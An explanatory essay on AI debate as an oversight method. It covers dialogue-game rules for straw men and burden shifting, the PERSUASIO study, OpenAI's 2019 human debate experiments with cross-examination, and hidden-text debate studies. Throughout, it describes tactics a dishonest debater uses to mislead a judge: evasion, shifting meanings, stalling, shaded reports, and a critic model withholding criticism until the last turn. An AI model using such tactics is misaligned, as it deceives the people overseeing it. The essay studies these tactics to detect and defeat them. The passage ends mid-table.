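The second row formalizes the obligation to defend a standpoint. Someone who faces a "why" may give reasons or withdraw the claim, but may not demand that the challenger prove the opposite. Repeating a claim answers a "question" about whether one holds it, but not a "why", which is a request for reasons.

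The language has no move for asking what a word means, because a speaker can use "question" only to ask whether the other side accepts a statement. B's reply "What counts as load?" therefore fits nowhere in the table, and a program using these rules could detect only that B hadn't answered yet.

Prakken warns against reading the table as a list of strict duties. He says a participant's only strict obligation is to make some allowed move when its turn comes. Some protocols let a party ignore an irrelevant challenge or postpone an answer that may turn out to be unnecessary. Others let a party raise a point of order to argue that the challenger should carry the burden of proof.

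### The patch debate in formal moves

Suppose the protocol lets a debater reply to any earlier move. In the next table, *ready* stands for "the patch can go to the trial group", *unsafe* for "the patch is not safe enough for the trial group", *passed* for "the patch passed its load test", and *never* for "the patch can never fail".

| Turn | Words | Formal move | A's store | B's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
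| 1 (A) | "The patch can go to the trial group." | claim *ready* | *ready* | empty |
| 2 (B) | "No, it's unsafe." | claim *unsafe*, in reply to turn 1 | *ready* | *unsafe* |
| 3 (A) | "Why is it unsafe?" | why *unsafe*, in reply to turn 2 | *ready* | *unsafe* |
| 4 (B) | "Why is it ready?" | why *ready*, in reply to turn 1 | *ready* | *unsafe* |
| 5 (A) | "Because it passed its load test." | *ready* since *passed*, in reply to turn 4 | *ready, passed* | *unsafe* |
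| 6 (B) | "It passed, but prove that it can never fail." | concede *passed*, in reply to turn 5; why *never*, in reply to nothing | *ready, passed* | *unsafe, passed* |
| 7 (A) | "I never said that." | retract *never*, in reply to turn 6 | *ready, passed* | *unsafe, passed* |

The straw man comes at turn 6, when B challenges *never*. That claim isn't in A's store, so the challenge has no earlier move to reply to. A's answer is formally a retraction, but since A never held the claim, it only declares that A isn't committed to it and leaves the store unchanged. The program should also keep a history of the store, because if A had claimed *never* at the start and then withdrawn it, B's challenge would be out of date, which is a lesser fault than inventing a position.

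Burden shifting is harder to detect. At turn 4, B responds to a request for reasons with its own request, "why *ready*", but that is also a legal reply to turn 1. B may only want A, who spoke first, to give reasons first. If B had used turn 6 to say "It's unsafe because it corrupted data in testing", its question at turn 4 would have been acceptable. But A's challenge from turn 3 is still open when the debate ends, which is the sign of burden shifting. B had two turns in which to give a reason for *unsafe* or withdraw it, and did neither.

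### Making an open challenge count

Debaters have no incentive to answer a challenge unless ignoring it affects the result. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) describes a scoring rule that could penalize ignoring one. Each move after the first either attacks an earlier move by the other side or surrenders to it. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is "out". A move is "out" if at least one attack on it is "in". The side defending the opening claim is ahead whenever that claim is "in".

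In Prakken's example protocols, one claim can't reply to another, so applying this rule to the patch debate means treating B's counterclaim as an ordinary attack. Nobody answered turn 3, so it is in, and B's claim at turn 2 is out. B conceded the only reason A gave at turn 5, so turn 5 is in and B's challenge at turn 4 is out. Both attacks on A's opening claim have failed, so A wins. B loses because it left its own claim undefended, which is the result a rule against burden shifting should produce.

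This result depends on recognizing the straw man. If a program wrongly treats *never* as one of A's reasons at turn 5, B's challenge at turn 6 becomes a legal attack on that reason, and A's reply, "I never said that", becomes a surrender. Turn 6 is then in, which puts turn 5 out, turn 4 in and A's opening claim out. B wins because of a single matching error, even though A only denied a position it never took.

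The rule also doesn't check whether a reason is true. If B had answered turn 3 with an invented crash, B would have been ahead until A replied. A could challenge the claim, and B would then have to support it with something else. This makes lying harder work, but a model that easily writes plausible detail could keep inventing support for a long time.

Rules like these can also hurt an honest debater. Prakken notes that they let a party avoid losing by challenging every reason the other side gives, then the reasons for those reasons, and so on. He calls this filibustering. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the last speaker can also leave a challenge open by asking "why?" after the other side's final turn. A detector should therefore ignore challenges that the other side had no turn to answer.

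Prakken mentions two remedies for filibustering. The parties can agree beforehand on a body of knowledge that neither may challenge, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof after a challenge, so that the challenger has to argue against the claim. In an AI debate the judge could do this, for example by telling B to explain what was wrong with the load test. The reversal resembles burden shifting in the transcript, but a neutral party imposes it, for a reason that applies to both sides.

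A stricter protocol could stop burden shifting at the turn where it happens. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) proposes a system for arguing about whether chemicals cause cancer. Anyone who asserts a claim must give an argument for it as soon as another participant queries it. Walton and Krabbe's rules likewise require each turn to deal with every challenge in the previous one. Under either system, B would have to answer turn 3 before doing anything else. Walton and Krabbe's rules would still let B add its own "why?" to that answer, which seems about right.

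The drawback of Walton and Krabbe's system is that it is rigid. Prakken tries to fit an ordinary argument about whether a car is safe into it. Olga accepts that the owner's car has an airbag but denies that this makes it safe. Under the rules she must also respond at once to the unstated premise that cars with airbags are safe. If she concedes it, she has to concede the whole dispute or take something back. If she challenges it, the owner has to defend a premise that he never defends in the original conversation. When turns are short, a duty to answer everything also favours whoever asks the most questions. I expect a compromise would work better in AI debate, such as giving a party one or two turns to answer a challenge to its main claim.

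### Paraphrase, implied premises and inference

The worked example uses one fixed label for each statement, but real debaters word the same statement in different ways. In *The Straw Man Fallacy*, Walton (2014) proposes searching an arguer's commitments with an "inference engine", a program that decides whether a statement is in the arguer's commitment store. An attack can be a straw man only if the statement it attributes to the arguer is not in the store. Walton specified how such engines should work but did not build one, and the difficult part is deciding what counts as being in the store.

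A dispute between two historians shows why comparing quotations may not settle whether a summary is fair. Walton and Macagno describe how A. J. P. Taylor answered a hostile review by Hugh Trevor-Roper in 1961. Taylor printed a table that set sentences from the review beside passages from his own book. In one sentence, Trevor-Roper wrote that Taylor thought Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's demands, but the matching passage contained no such claim. Trevor-Roper replied that he was summarizing a thesis spread over many passages, so no single quotation could confirm or refute his version. Walton and Macagno find his reply weak as a whole, but they accept that a summary can be fair without matching any one sentence. A program that compares B's version with A's sentences one at a time would flag every summary of this kind.

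Small changes of wording can be just as hard to judge. In 1999 Al Gore said in an interview, "I took the initiative in creating the Internet", and his critics reported that he claimed to have invented it. Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb but didn't build it himself, which suggests that the critics misread the phrase unfairly. But saying that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening an international court seems to imply that he opened it. Walton and Macagno conclude that Gore's remark was at best ambiguous, and that anyone who reports an ambiguous remark must give reasons for choosing one reading. A debate protocol could adopt the same default, requiring B to justify its reading of A's words rather than requiring A to disprove it.

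Implied premises are a second source of error. When A says that the patch is ready because it passed its load test, Prakken's basic rules add only *passed* to A's store. If B then asks why passing the test is enough, a program using that store would flag a fair question as a straw man. Mackenzie's system and Walton and Krabbe's avoid this by also adding the link "if the patch passed, it is ready". But this link covers only this patch. If B objects that A would release anything that passes a load test, B is attacking a general policy, and the store doesn't show whether A's argument relies on one.

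The program also needs a rule for what follows from the store. Pointing out an unwelcome consequence of the opponent's claims is a normal way to argue, so the program can't flag B every time it attributes to A a statement that A didn't make. It also can't hold A to every logical consequence of its claims, because nobody can foresee them all. As a compromise, Mackenzie counts only immediate consequences. If a party holds *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*", it must accept *q* or take something back, but its opponent can't hold it to *r* straight away. This limit is reasonable for people, but if two language models can follow long chains of reasoning, it may be better to let B draw the further conclusion as long as B shows each step.

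The same problems affect the test for burden shifting. Suppose that B answers "Why is it unsafe?" with "Because it's dangerous to run". Formally, B has given a reason and closed the challenge, but the reason only repeats the claim. Mackenzie's rules forbid a party to support a claim with one that the other side has already challenged. To apply this rule, though, a program has to recognize that "dangerous to run" and "unsafe" are the same claim in different words. A single similarity threshold is unlikely to work well both for this and for detecting straw men, where the program has to notice when similarly worded sentences differ in meaning.

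### PERSUASIO

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) implements Prakken's system as a platform called PERSUASIO. Debaters write up to five ordinary sentences per turn. A language model labels each sentence as one of the six moves and updates the stores. The platform shows debaters which kinds of reply are available, and it allows late replies. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or by retracting its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

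The researchers collected 192 debates about UK government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. In 144 of them both debaters were models, in 36 a person faced a model, and in 12 both were people. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine model configurations. The students did not know whether they were facing a person or a machine. The configurations were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each run in three versions. The base version wrote its reply in one step. A multi-agent version used separate prompts to list the permitted replies, draft candidate sentences and choose the most persuasive ones. A third version also retrieved examples from a database of political arguments.

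To measure how persuasive the debaters seemed, Robinson and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which speaker argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 judgements. The researchers then ranked the debaters twice, once from these judgements and once from the formal wins and losses, counting a draw as half a win for each side. Both rankings used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

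$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

All nine model configurations ranked above every person for perceived persuasiveness. The formal ranking was much more mixed, and a student came first. The text of the paper counts six people in the formal top ten, but its table of rankings shows five. These are some of the positions, with averages calculated from the same table:

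| Debater | Rank by perceived persuasiveness | Rank by formal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, base | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |
| Average of the nine model configurations | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Average of the 13 students | 16.0 | 13.9 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that models sound more persuasive than they are by formal standards. The two rankings differ a lot, putting 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders. But on average the models still did better than the students on formal outcomes, and students filled all of the bottom eight places. Only the best students were competitive. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

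### Winning by not giving up

The formal ranking mostly measures which debaters concede. A debater that never concedes can't lose, however many challenges it leaves unanswered, and a draw counts as half a win. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others, and that a neutral adjudicator might reach different results. Their prompts may have made this problem worse by telling the models that concessions and retractions are the least persuasive moves. If B behaved in PERSUASIO as it does in the patch debate, the ranking would not penalize its burden shifting, whereas B would lose the same exchange under Prakken's "in" and "out" rule.

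The platform may even make burden shifting easy. The multi-agent version drafts replies to each of the opponent's sentences and then selects between one and five of them, mainly for persuasiveness and consistency. If A makes a claim and also asks B for reasons, the selected replies can include a challenge to A's claim but leave out B's answer. A "why" question usually just asks the opponent to meet a burden of proof they already have. It shifts the burden when a debater asks it in place of an answer they owe, though Robinson and colleagues describe the prompt that writes these questions as shifting the burden in general.

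An honest debater who narrows its opening claim, say from "ready" to "ready for a trial with 50 users", may have to retract the original version, which could immediately lose it the debate. McBurney and Parsons include a separate move for qualifying a claim after a challenge. AI debate probably needs a similar move, because otherwise honest debaters would have an incentive to defend overstatements.

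### Errors in the labels

Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling on 60 sentences, about ten for each move. All three models scored about 0.60 to 0.62 on macro-F1, the average of the scores for the six moves. Much of the difficulty came from confusing "why" with "question". When the researchers removed "why" from the test, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78, and removing "question" had a similar effect. They chose GPT-4o to label the debates that involved people.

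These are about the worst two moves to confuse when detecting burden shifting. If the program labels "Why is it unsafe?" as a question, B can answer it legally by repeating that the patch is unsafe, and the challenge disappears from the record. The labelling instructions could cause this mistake, because one rule assigns requests for justification to "why", while another assigns every interrogative without the word "why" to "question". "Which fault makes the patch unsafe?" fits both rules. "Prove that it can never fail" is not a question and doesn't contain "why", so the program could label it as a claim.

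Late answers may also be mislabelled. The labeller is given only the two preceding turns, and its instructions let it label a sentence as a "since" move only if a challenge came before it. If B answers A's challenge four turns later, the program may record the answer as a new claim. A detector that looked for open challenges would then wrongly report that B never answered.

The program updates the stores by asking a language model whether a speaker's store already contains a new statement or a similar one. The labelling test did not cover this step. This check is a sensible way to keep duplicates out, but using it to find straw men would be risky. "The patch will hold up in the trial" and "the patch will hold up" are similar sentences, so the check could miss a straw man if B attacked the second as if A had said it. The program may also discard a qualification as a near-duplicate, for example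 if A first says that the patch is ready and later adds that it is ready only for a small trial. A's store would then keep only the broader claim, and B's attack on it would look fair.

Some of these figures are probably out of date, since the models are from 2024 and 2025 and current ones would likely label the moves more accurately. However, better labelling would not change how the platform decides who wins. The results also come from a single political topic where, unlike in AI debate, neither side had a correct answer to defend.

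Nobody marked the straw men or cases of burden shifting in the debates, so the study can't show how many of them could be detected from the stores. Robinson and colleagues released all 192 transcripts, which would allow such a test. Human readers could mark the misrepresented positions and unanswered challenges, and a program could then look for them using only the stores and the reply table. The same marks would show whether the debaters that crowdworkers found most persuasive also left the most challenges unanswered.

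## OpenAI's debates between human experts in 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates between people and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to avoid losing. Unlike the political debates on PERSUASIO, these had a correct answer. The team wanted a format in which debaters who evaded would lose, and it did not label fallacies. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the failures and attempted fixes. The other main researchers were Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written the original debate proposal.

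The human debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems. Barnes and her colleagues compared the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. They reasoned that if no set of rules could get helpful answers out of human experts, training a machine with superhuman expertise to give them would probably be hard too.

### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

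One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays almost exactly the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. Good questions were hard to find. The team had trouble with one about slinky springs because videos showed what the spring does but none of the debaters could explain why. With several others, the researchers started writing the dishonest argument and realized it was fairly reasonable.

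The researchers originally planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text and crowdworkers would judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the crowdworkers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only a single explanation of the right or wrong answer. But the crowdworkers rushed. The researchers switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour.

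The team then dropped the statistical comparisons in favour of the 90% target. It reasoned that debate is trustworthy only if honesty has a large, systematic advantage, and barely beating a baseline doesn't show one. Dropping the comparisons let the researchers change the rules quickly, but the resulting evidence is qualitative. They reported no accuracy figures for any version of the rules and no count of the evasions a judge noticed.

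### How the dishonest side escaped

Barnes and colleagues found that in free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore a question or a request to focus on one point. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant, and then asked the honest side a new question. The researchers noted that this debater was pretending not to understand to play for time. The reply resembles "What counts as load?" in the patch debate, but it also gave the opponent something else to answer. A judge who saw only the transcript couldn't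 be sure that the confusion was fake.

The dishonest side could also win by choosing how to break down the problem. If it set up a misleading framework first, its claims within that framework could all be true and still lead to the wrong answer. The honest debater then spent their turns attacking the opponent's argument instead of presenting their own. This is harder to catch than an ignored question because no single sentence is false or evasive.

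### Simultaneous statements and recursion

The first fix made the debate symmetrical. Both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then both wrote objections at the same time. This stopped either side from setting the framework for the other. It also makes burden shifting harder, although the team didn't present it that way. In the patch debate, B would have to give its own reasons for thinking the patch unsafe before seeing A's argument, so it couldn't rely only on "Prove it will not fail".

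Simultaneous turns don't remove every advantage of timing. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, discusses recent training experiments in which a critic model learned to save its most damaging criticism for the final turn. A reply to the post points out that debaters who speak simultaneously may still both hold back until the end. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes a simple check for such problems, based on a mathematical model of debate. If reversing the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well.

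The second fix was recursion, repeatedly narrowing the debate to one disputed part of an argument. In each round, a debater supported their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. The other side could object to any claim or to how the claims fitted together. The first debater then conceded or challenged each objection. One challenged objection became the whole subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

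Recursion makes it risky to ignore an objection, because the debate may come to depend on it. It also saves the judge a lot of work. If every claim depends on three others, five rounds of narrowing lead to one of 243 claims at the lowest level, and the judge mainly has to assess that one. Debaters could also refer to earlier text by number, and the judge could trust that the number stood for the exact words. This prevented debaters from misquoting the text, but they could still misread it.

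The team told judges that one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful, and that a debater should lose if there was compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. The original debate proposal had suggested this penalty. It also simplifies the judge's task, since finding evidence of one lie can be much easier than weighing two complete arguments. The researchers admitted that the assumption of an honest debater might not hold in practice, and that they hadn't worked out how it would affect training.

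### A claim with two meanings

Narrowing the debate exposed a new problem. A short claim taken out of context often had several reasonable meanings, and the dishonest debater could pick whichever was most convenient. Barnes and colleagues describe a claim *X* that is supposed to support a conclusion *Y*. The claim can be read as *X1*, which is true but doesn't imply *Y*, or as *X2*, which implies *Y* but is false. If the honest debater challenges *X*, the dishonest one says *X* meant *X1*. If the honest debater challenges the step from *X* to *Y*, the dishonest one says *X* meant *X2*.

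This is close to the motte and bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. It is also a kind of reverse straw man, because the debater reinterprets its own earlier statement. A commitment store wouldn't help much, because the words on record stay the same.

The team illustrated the problem with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. After one round of narrowing, the dispute is about whether there are 5 primes up to 10 or 4. The dishonest debater defends its answer of 5 by splitting the range at 5 and claiming that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". There are 3 primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so the total seems to be 5.

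"Between" is ambiguous, but no reading makes both the claim and the addition correct. If it includes 5, the second range does contain 2 primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7.

The other example came from the physics debates. An iceberg with a large air bubble in it floats in a full tub, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg then sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows. The iceberg does sink lower, but it displaces almost the same amount of water as before, so nothing spills. Before the air escapes, ice and air together fill the space below the waterline. Afterwards, ice alone fills almost the same volume, so more of the ice is under water.

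| | Primes | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *X* | "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10." | "The iceberg's displacement increases." |
| *X1*, true but useless | The range includes 5, so the total counts 5 twice. | The ice alone displaces more water. |
| *X2*, useful but false | The range starts after 5, where there is only one prime. | Ice and air together displace more water. |
| Conclusion *Y* | There are 5 primes up to 10. | The water spills over. |

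If a phrase has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one its opponent means, but the iceberg phrase had more. "Weight" could mean a downward force or mass times gravity, which differ slightly because air also buoys up the iceberg, and "displacement" could include displaced air. Some ambiguity always remains when the judge can't read enough text to rule out every alternative. The honest debater could explain that its opponent had used the phrase one way in the first round and another in the second, but Barnes and her colleagues found that this didn't work reliably within a few hundred characters. They also couldn't tell judges to punish ambiguity, because honest debaters write ambiguous sentences too.

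### Questioning a copy

The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that haven't seen the later debate. The debater picks one of the opponent's earlier statements and writes a question about it in up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent from just after it wrote that statement answers within the same limit. The debater can put the question to about ten such copies, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

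In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" meant the ice and the air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copies usually say "only the ice", it attacks the last step of the argument, because more submerged ice doesn't mean more displaced water in total. If they usually say "ice and air", it attacks the first step, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Either way, it can quote the answer if its opponent later switches to the other meaning.

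The frozen copy has to answer without information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. It can vary its answers at random, but then the copies are likely to contradict each other. If ten copies each pick one of the two meanings independently and with equal probability, they will all agree only about 0.2% of the time. Even if each copy picks the same preferred meaning 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least two of the ten will contradict each other.

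Barnes and her colleagues hoped that refusals would be visible too. If a copy says that neither reading is right, the honest debater can rephrase the question to address the complaint and ask again. If the copy still won't answer, the honest debater can show the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion. An opponent that won't say whether a claim is true also shouldn't be able to rely on that claim in the next round. Such an exchange comes closer to catching evasion than an ordinary transcript does, because the judge sees a specific question next to a non-answer.

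The method also suggests a test for straw men. Suppose B says that A thinks the patch can never fail. A copy of A from the moment of its original claim could say whether it meant that, and it would have no chance to adjust its position after hearing the attack. The 2019 rules let only debaters ask questions, and only of their opponents, so B would have to question the copy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, defines cross-examination so that either debater or the judge can question copies of both sides. But a debater that expected such a check could word its original claim vaguely, and every copy could then give the modest reading.

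Cross-examination is less useful against burden shifting. Every copy of B could answer "Which fault makes the patch unsafe?" with "A has to prove that it's safe," so the answers would be consistent. The honest debater could show that B had named no fault, but the judge would still need to know that B owed a reason.

The team couldn't copy human debaters, so it had to approximate cross-examination. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to an earlier round. The opponent then committed to an answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could have kept going back to prevent the debate from ending. The researchers thought cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they were testing this approximation mostly on themselves.

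### Evasion, instability and draws

Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about cross-examination but expected that some dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably by mixing evasion and inconsistency. Their argument for it assumes that a debater eventually has to say something specific to make its case. A very evasive debater might persuade the judge without ever saying enough for its opponent to pin it down.

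The researchers also worried that training wouldn't settle on a stable way of playing. To exploit an ambiguity, a dishonest debater needs its copies to agree on a meaning that its opponent can't predict. But if the opponent is a copy of the same model, it can predict whatever the other copies can. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they have no secret way to coordinate. Any habit that helps them match each other also lets the other team predict their move and beat it. The researchers suspect the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. Training could then keep shifting from one strategy to another, or produce strange behaviour.

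Another concern was that a dishonest debater could force a draw by causing delay or confusion, and that cross-examination might give it new ways to do so. An argument too large for either side to check could also force a draw. Barnes and Christiano later discussed this problem in *Debate update*.

Kovařík and Carey show how a debater can stall without lying in their model. The debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who will hear only *N* facts from each side. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to rule out the right answer unless a second, unlikely fact also holds. The second fact does hold, but the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing it. In a worse case, the honest debater needs *k* facts to explain away each one. If each side has ten turns and *k* is 4, answering three such facts would take 12 turns.

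### Cross-examination with language models

Copying a debater is easy when it is a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that a developer can run several copies of a model or remove the earlier debate messages from its input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a similar form of cross-examination, in which a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask it to commit to whether a statement is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. A yes-or-no commitment leaves less room for evasion than a 200-character answer, but the debater would have to split a question like the one about displacement in two.

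Experiments called cross-examination have mostly tested something simpler. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model questions another about a factual claim the other has made. The examiner asks follow-up questions until it has no more, then uses any inconsistencies to decide whether the claim was true. This is useful for finding errors, but the model being questioned sees the earlier questions and answers, so it can keep its answers consistent more easily than a fresh copy could.

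*Cross-Examiner* (2025) checks whether a model's explanation of an answer is consistent with its other answers. The system splits the explanation into short subject-predicate-object statements and looks for patterns in them. It then generates yes-or-no questions, along with the answers a consistent model should give, and a separate checker compares these with the model's actual answers. A similar system could automate part of the honest debater's work by generating questions from B's argument and flagging contradictions. But in both studies the model being questioned isn't competing in a debate, so it has no particular incentive to evade questions. The studies provide little evidence about whether cross-examination catches a debater that has learned to be evasive.

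*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* calls for revisiting the 2019 work with today's reasoning models. The replies are more cautious. One debate researcher, who used to compete, argues that competitive debating is more useful for understanding how debates fail than for designing them. Another respondent warns that extra roles and rules may weaken the benefits of training a model against itself. I still think a direct test is worthwhile, because it would now take few resources. Researchers could have the same models debate with and without frozen copies, and count how often the dishonest side changes the meaning of a claim and how often the judge notices.

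Such a test would also need to cover debaters who mislead with true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a formal protocol in which one debater reports a series of probabilities. The cross-examiner's main job is to dispute these reports, and it can stop the debater and have the judge check one. The judge rejects a report only if it is off by more than a fixed margin, so a debater can shade every report slightly in the same direction and still win. Holland and colleagues prove that the information these shaded reports reveal about some unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The theorem is about what a transcript can carry and doesn't show that a judge would be misled. As a remedy, they propose looking for a persistent bias over several rounds, which suggests that a detector of slanted framing would also have to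 look at more than one reply at a time.

### Debating whether a debater is fair

Kovařík and Carey suggest responding more directly to stalling, manipulation and selective evidence by holding a second debate about whether one of the debaters is arguing fairly. They add that this debate may sometimes be even harder to judge than the original question.

This objection is more serious for some accusations than for others. If A accuses B of a straw man, the judge can often decide by comparing two short passages. But if B accuses A of leaving out an important test result, the judge has to know whether that result matters to the safety of the patch, which is much of what the first debate was about. The misleading frameworks in the physics debates are closer to the second case, because a judge who could tell that a framework was misleading might not have needed the debate.

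Argumentation theorists have worked on rules for such disputes. Erik Krabbe's *Metadialogues* (2002) lets either party challenge the last move as impermissible, but the accuser must then defend the charge in a separate dialogue. If the accuser wins, the other party withdraws the move and may try a different one; otherwise the move stands and the original discussion continues. The loser pays the costs of the separate dialogue, which is meant to discourage both fallacies and unwarranted charges.

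Krabbe admits that a party about to lose could challenge a move in the second dialogue, which would open a third, and so on. A fixed limit on the number of levels would stop this. He thinks a limit seems dogmatic for people but may work for machines. It would be easy to impose one in an AI debate.

In *Halting retreats to metadialogues*, Innocenti (2020) defends the idea of costs against van Eemeren and Houtlosser, who doubted that it had a theoretical basis. Her example is an essay demanding that people stop interrupting discussions of sexism with "not all men". She argues that the essay imposes a cost by exposing people who keep interrupting to resentment. But she concedes that even the winner of such a dispute bears some of the cost, because the original discussion has stalled in the meantime. In an AI debate, the costs would have to be turns or reward. One reply to *Suggestions for improving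 debate protocols in AI safety* describes such a rule, which lets a debater give up some reward in exchange for another round to expose a bad argument.

False accusations are a particular problem when a debater has little to lose. The 2019 team proposed but hadn't tested a way to catch changes of meaning using teams of two. While debaters A and B argue, their partners wait outside. If A suspects that B has changed their meaning, B's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. A's partner sees both answers and guesses which one came from B's partner. If the guess is correct, A's team wins the debate.

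A reader of Barnes and colleagues' post pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should make an accusation, even if it suspects nothing. Another reader suggested asking B and its partner the same yes-or-no question, with A winning if their answers differ. But A could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would probably disagree.

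The same risk applies to showing the judge one answer out of ten. If an honest debater misunderstands a question 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten copies will misunderstand it, and a dishonest opponent can present that copy's answer as a contradiction. The judge should therefore see all ten answers, or at least how many of them agree.

Even the threat of losing the debate does not always deter false accusations. Suppose an accusation wins the debate if the judge upholds it and loses the debate otherwise. A dishonest debater who would win 30% of the time by arguing fairly still gains from making false accusations if the judge upholds 35% of them. Under Krabbe's milder rule, a successful charge only forces the other side to withdraw a move. This lowers the stakes, but it gives debaters a reason to keep trying such moves, as they do when a judge merely ignores a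 straw man. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve automatic defeat for charges that a judge can settle by comparing quotations, such as an invented position or copies that clearly contradict each other. The judge would treat complaints about framing or dodging as ordinary arguments.

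## Debates about a hidden text with verified quotations

Comparing quotations settles a dispute only if the quotations are genuine. In 2023 and 2024, two teams ran debates about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Software marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, so the judge could tell which quotations were genuine. This exposes a debater who invents a line, but the opponent or the judge still has to notice when a debater misreads a real one.

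### A story the judge can't read

Both teams took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and used science fiction stories that the judges were unlikely to know. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters an advantage even if they are no smarter than the judge.

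For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and his colleagues at New York University recruited 19 people, mostly competitive student debaters, to debate and judge. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The judge saw the quotations highlighted, with numbers showing their position in the story. After each round, the judge could question the debaters. The judge also gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

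*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. In each of three rounds, both models wrote up to 150 words at the same time. A program searched the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled the quotation verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

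| Debaters and judge | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, human judge (2023) | 84% | 74% | 154 debates, 96 consultancies |
| GPT-4, human judge (2023) | 78% | 80% | 87 debates, 76 consultancies |
| GPT-4-Turbo, human judge (2024) | 88% | 78% | 953 judgements on 47 questions |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo judge (2024) | 76% | 54% | 47 questions |

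These results are historical, because both models are far weaker than current ones. In the 2023 debates between people, the advantage over consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team added consultancy partway through the project. Debate had no such advantage with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 debated badly. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. It was also worse at deceiving judges, fooling them only 13% of the time as a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants.

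The 2024 debaters were stronger partly because each wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Hiding the story from the judge mattered too, since Khan and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate on most tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams read the transcripts of the debates and consultancies that judges got wrong, and labelled the causes. One wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

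| Cause | Debates, 2023 | Consultancies, 2023 | Debates, 2024 | Consultancies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
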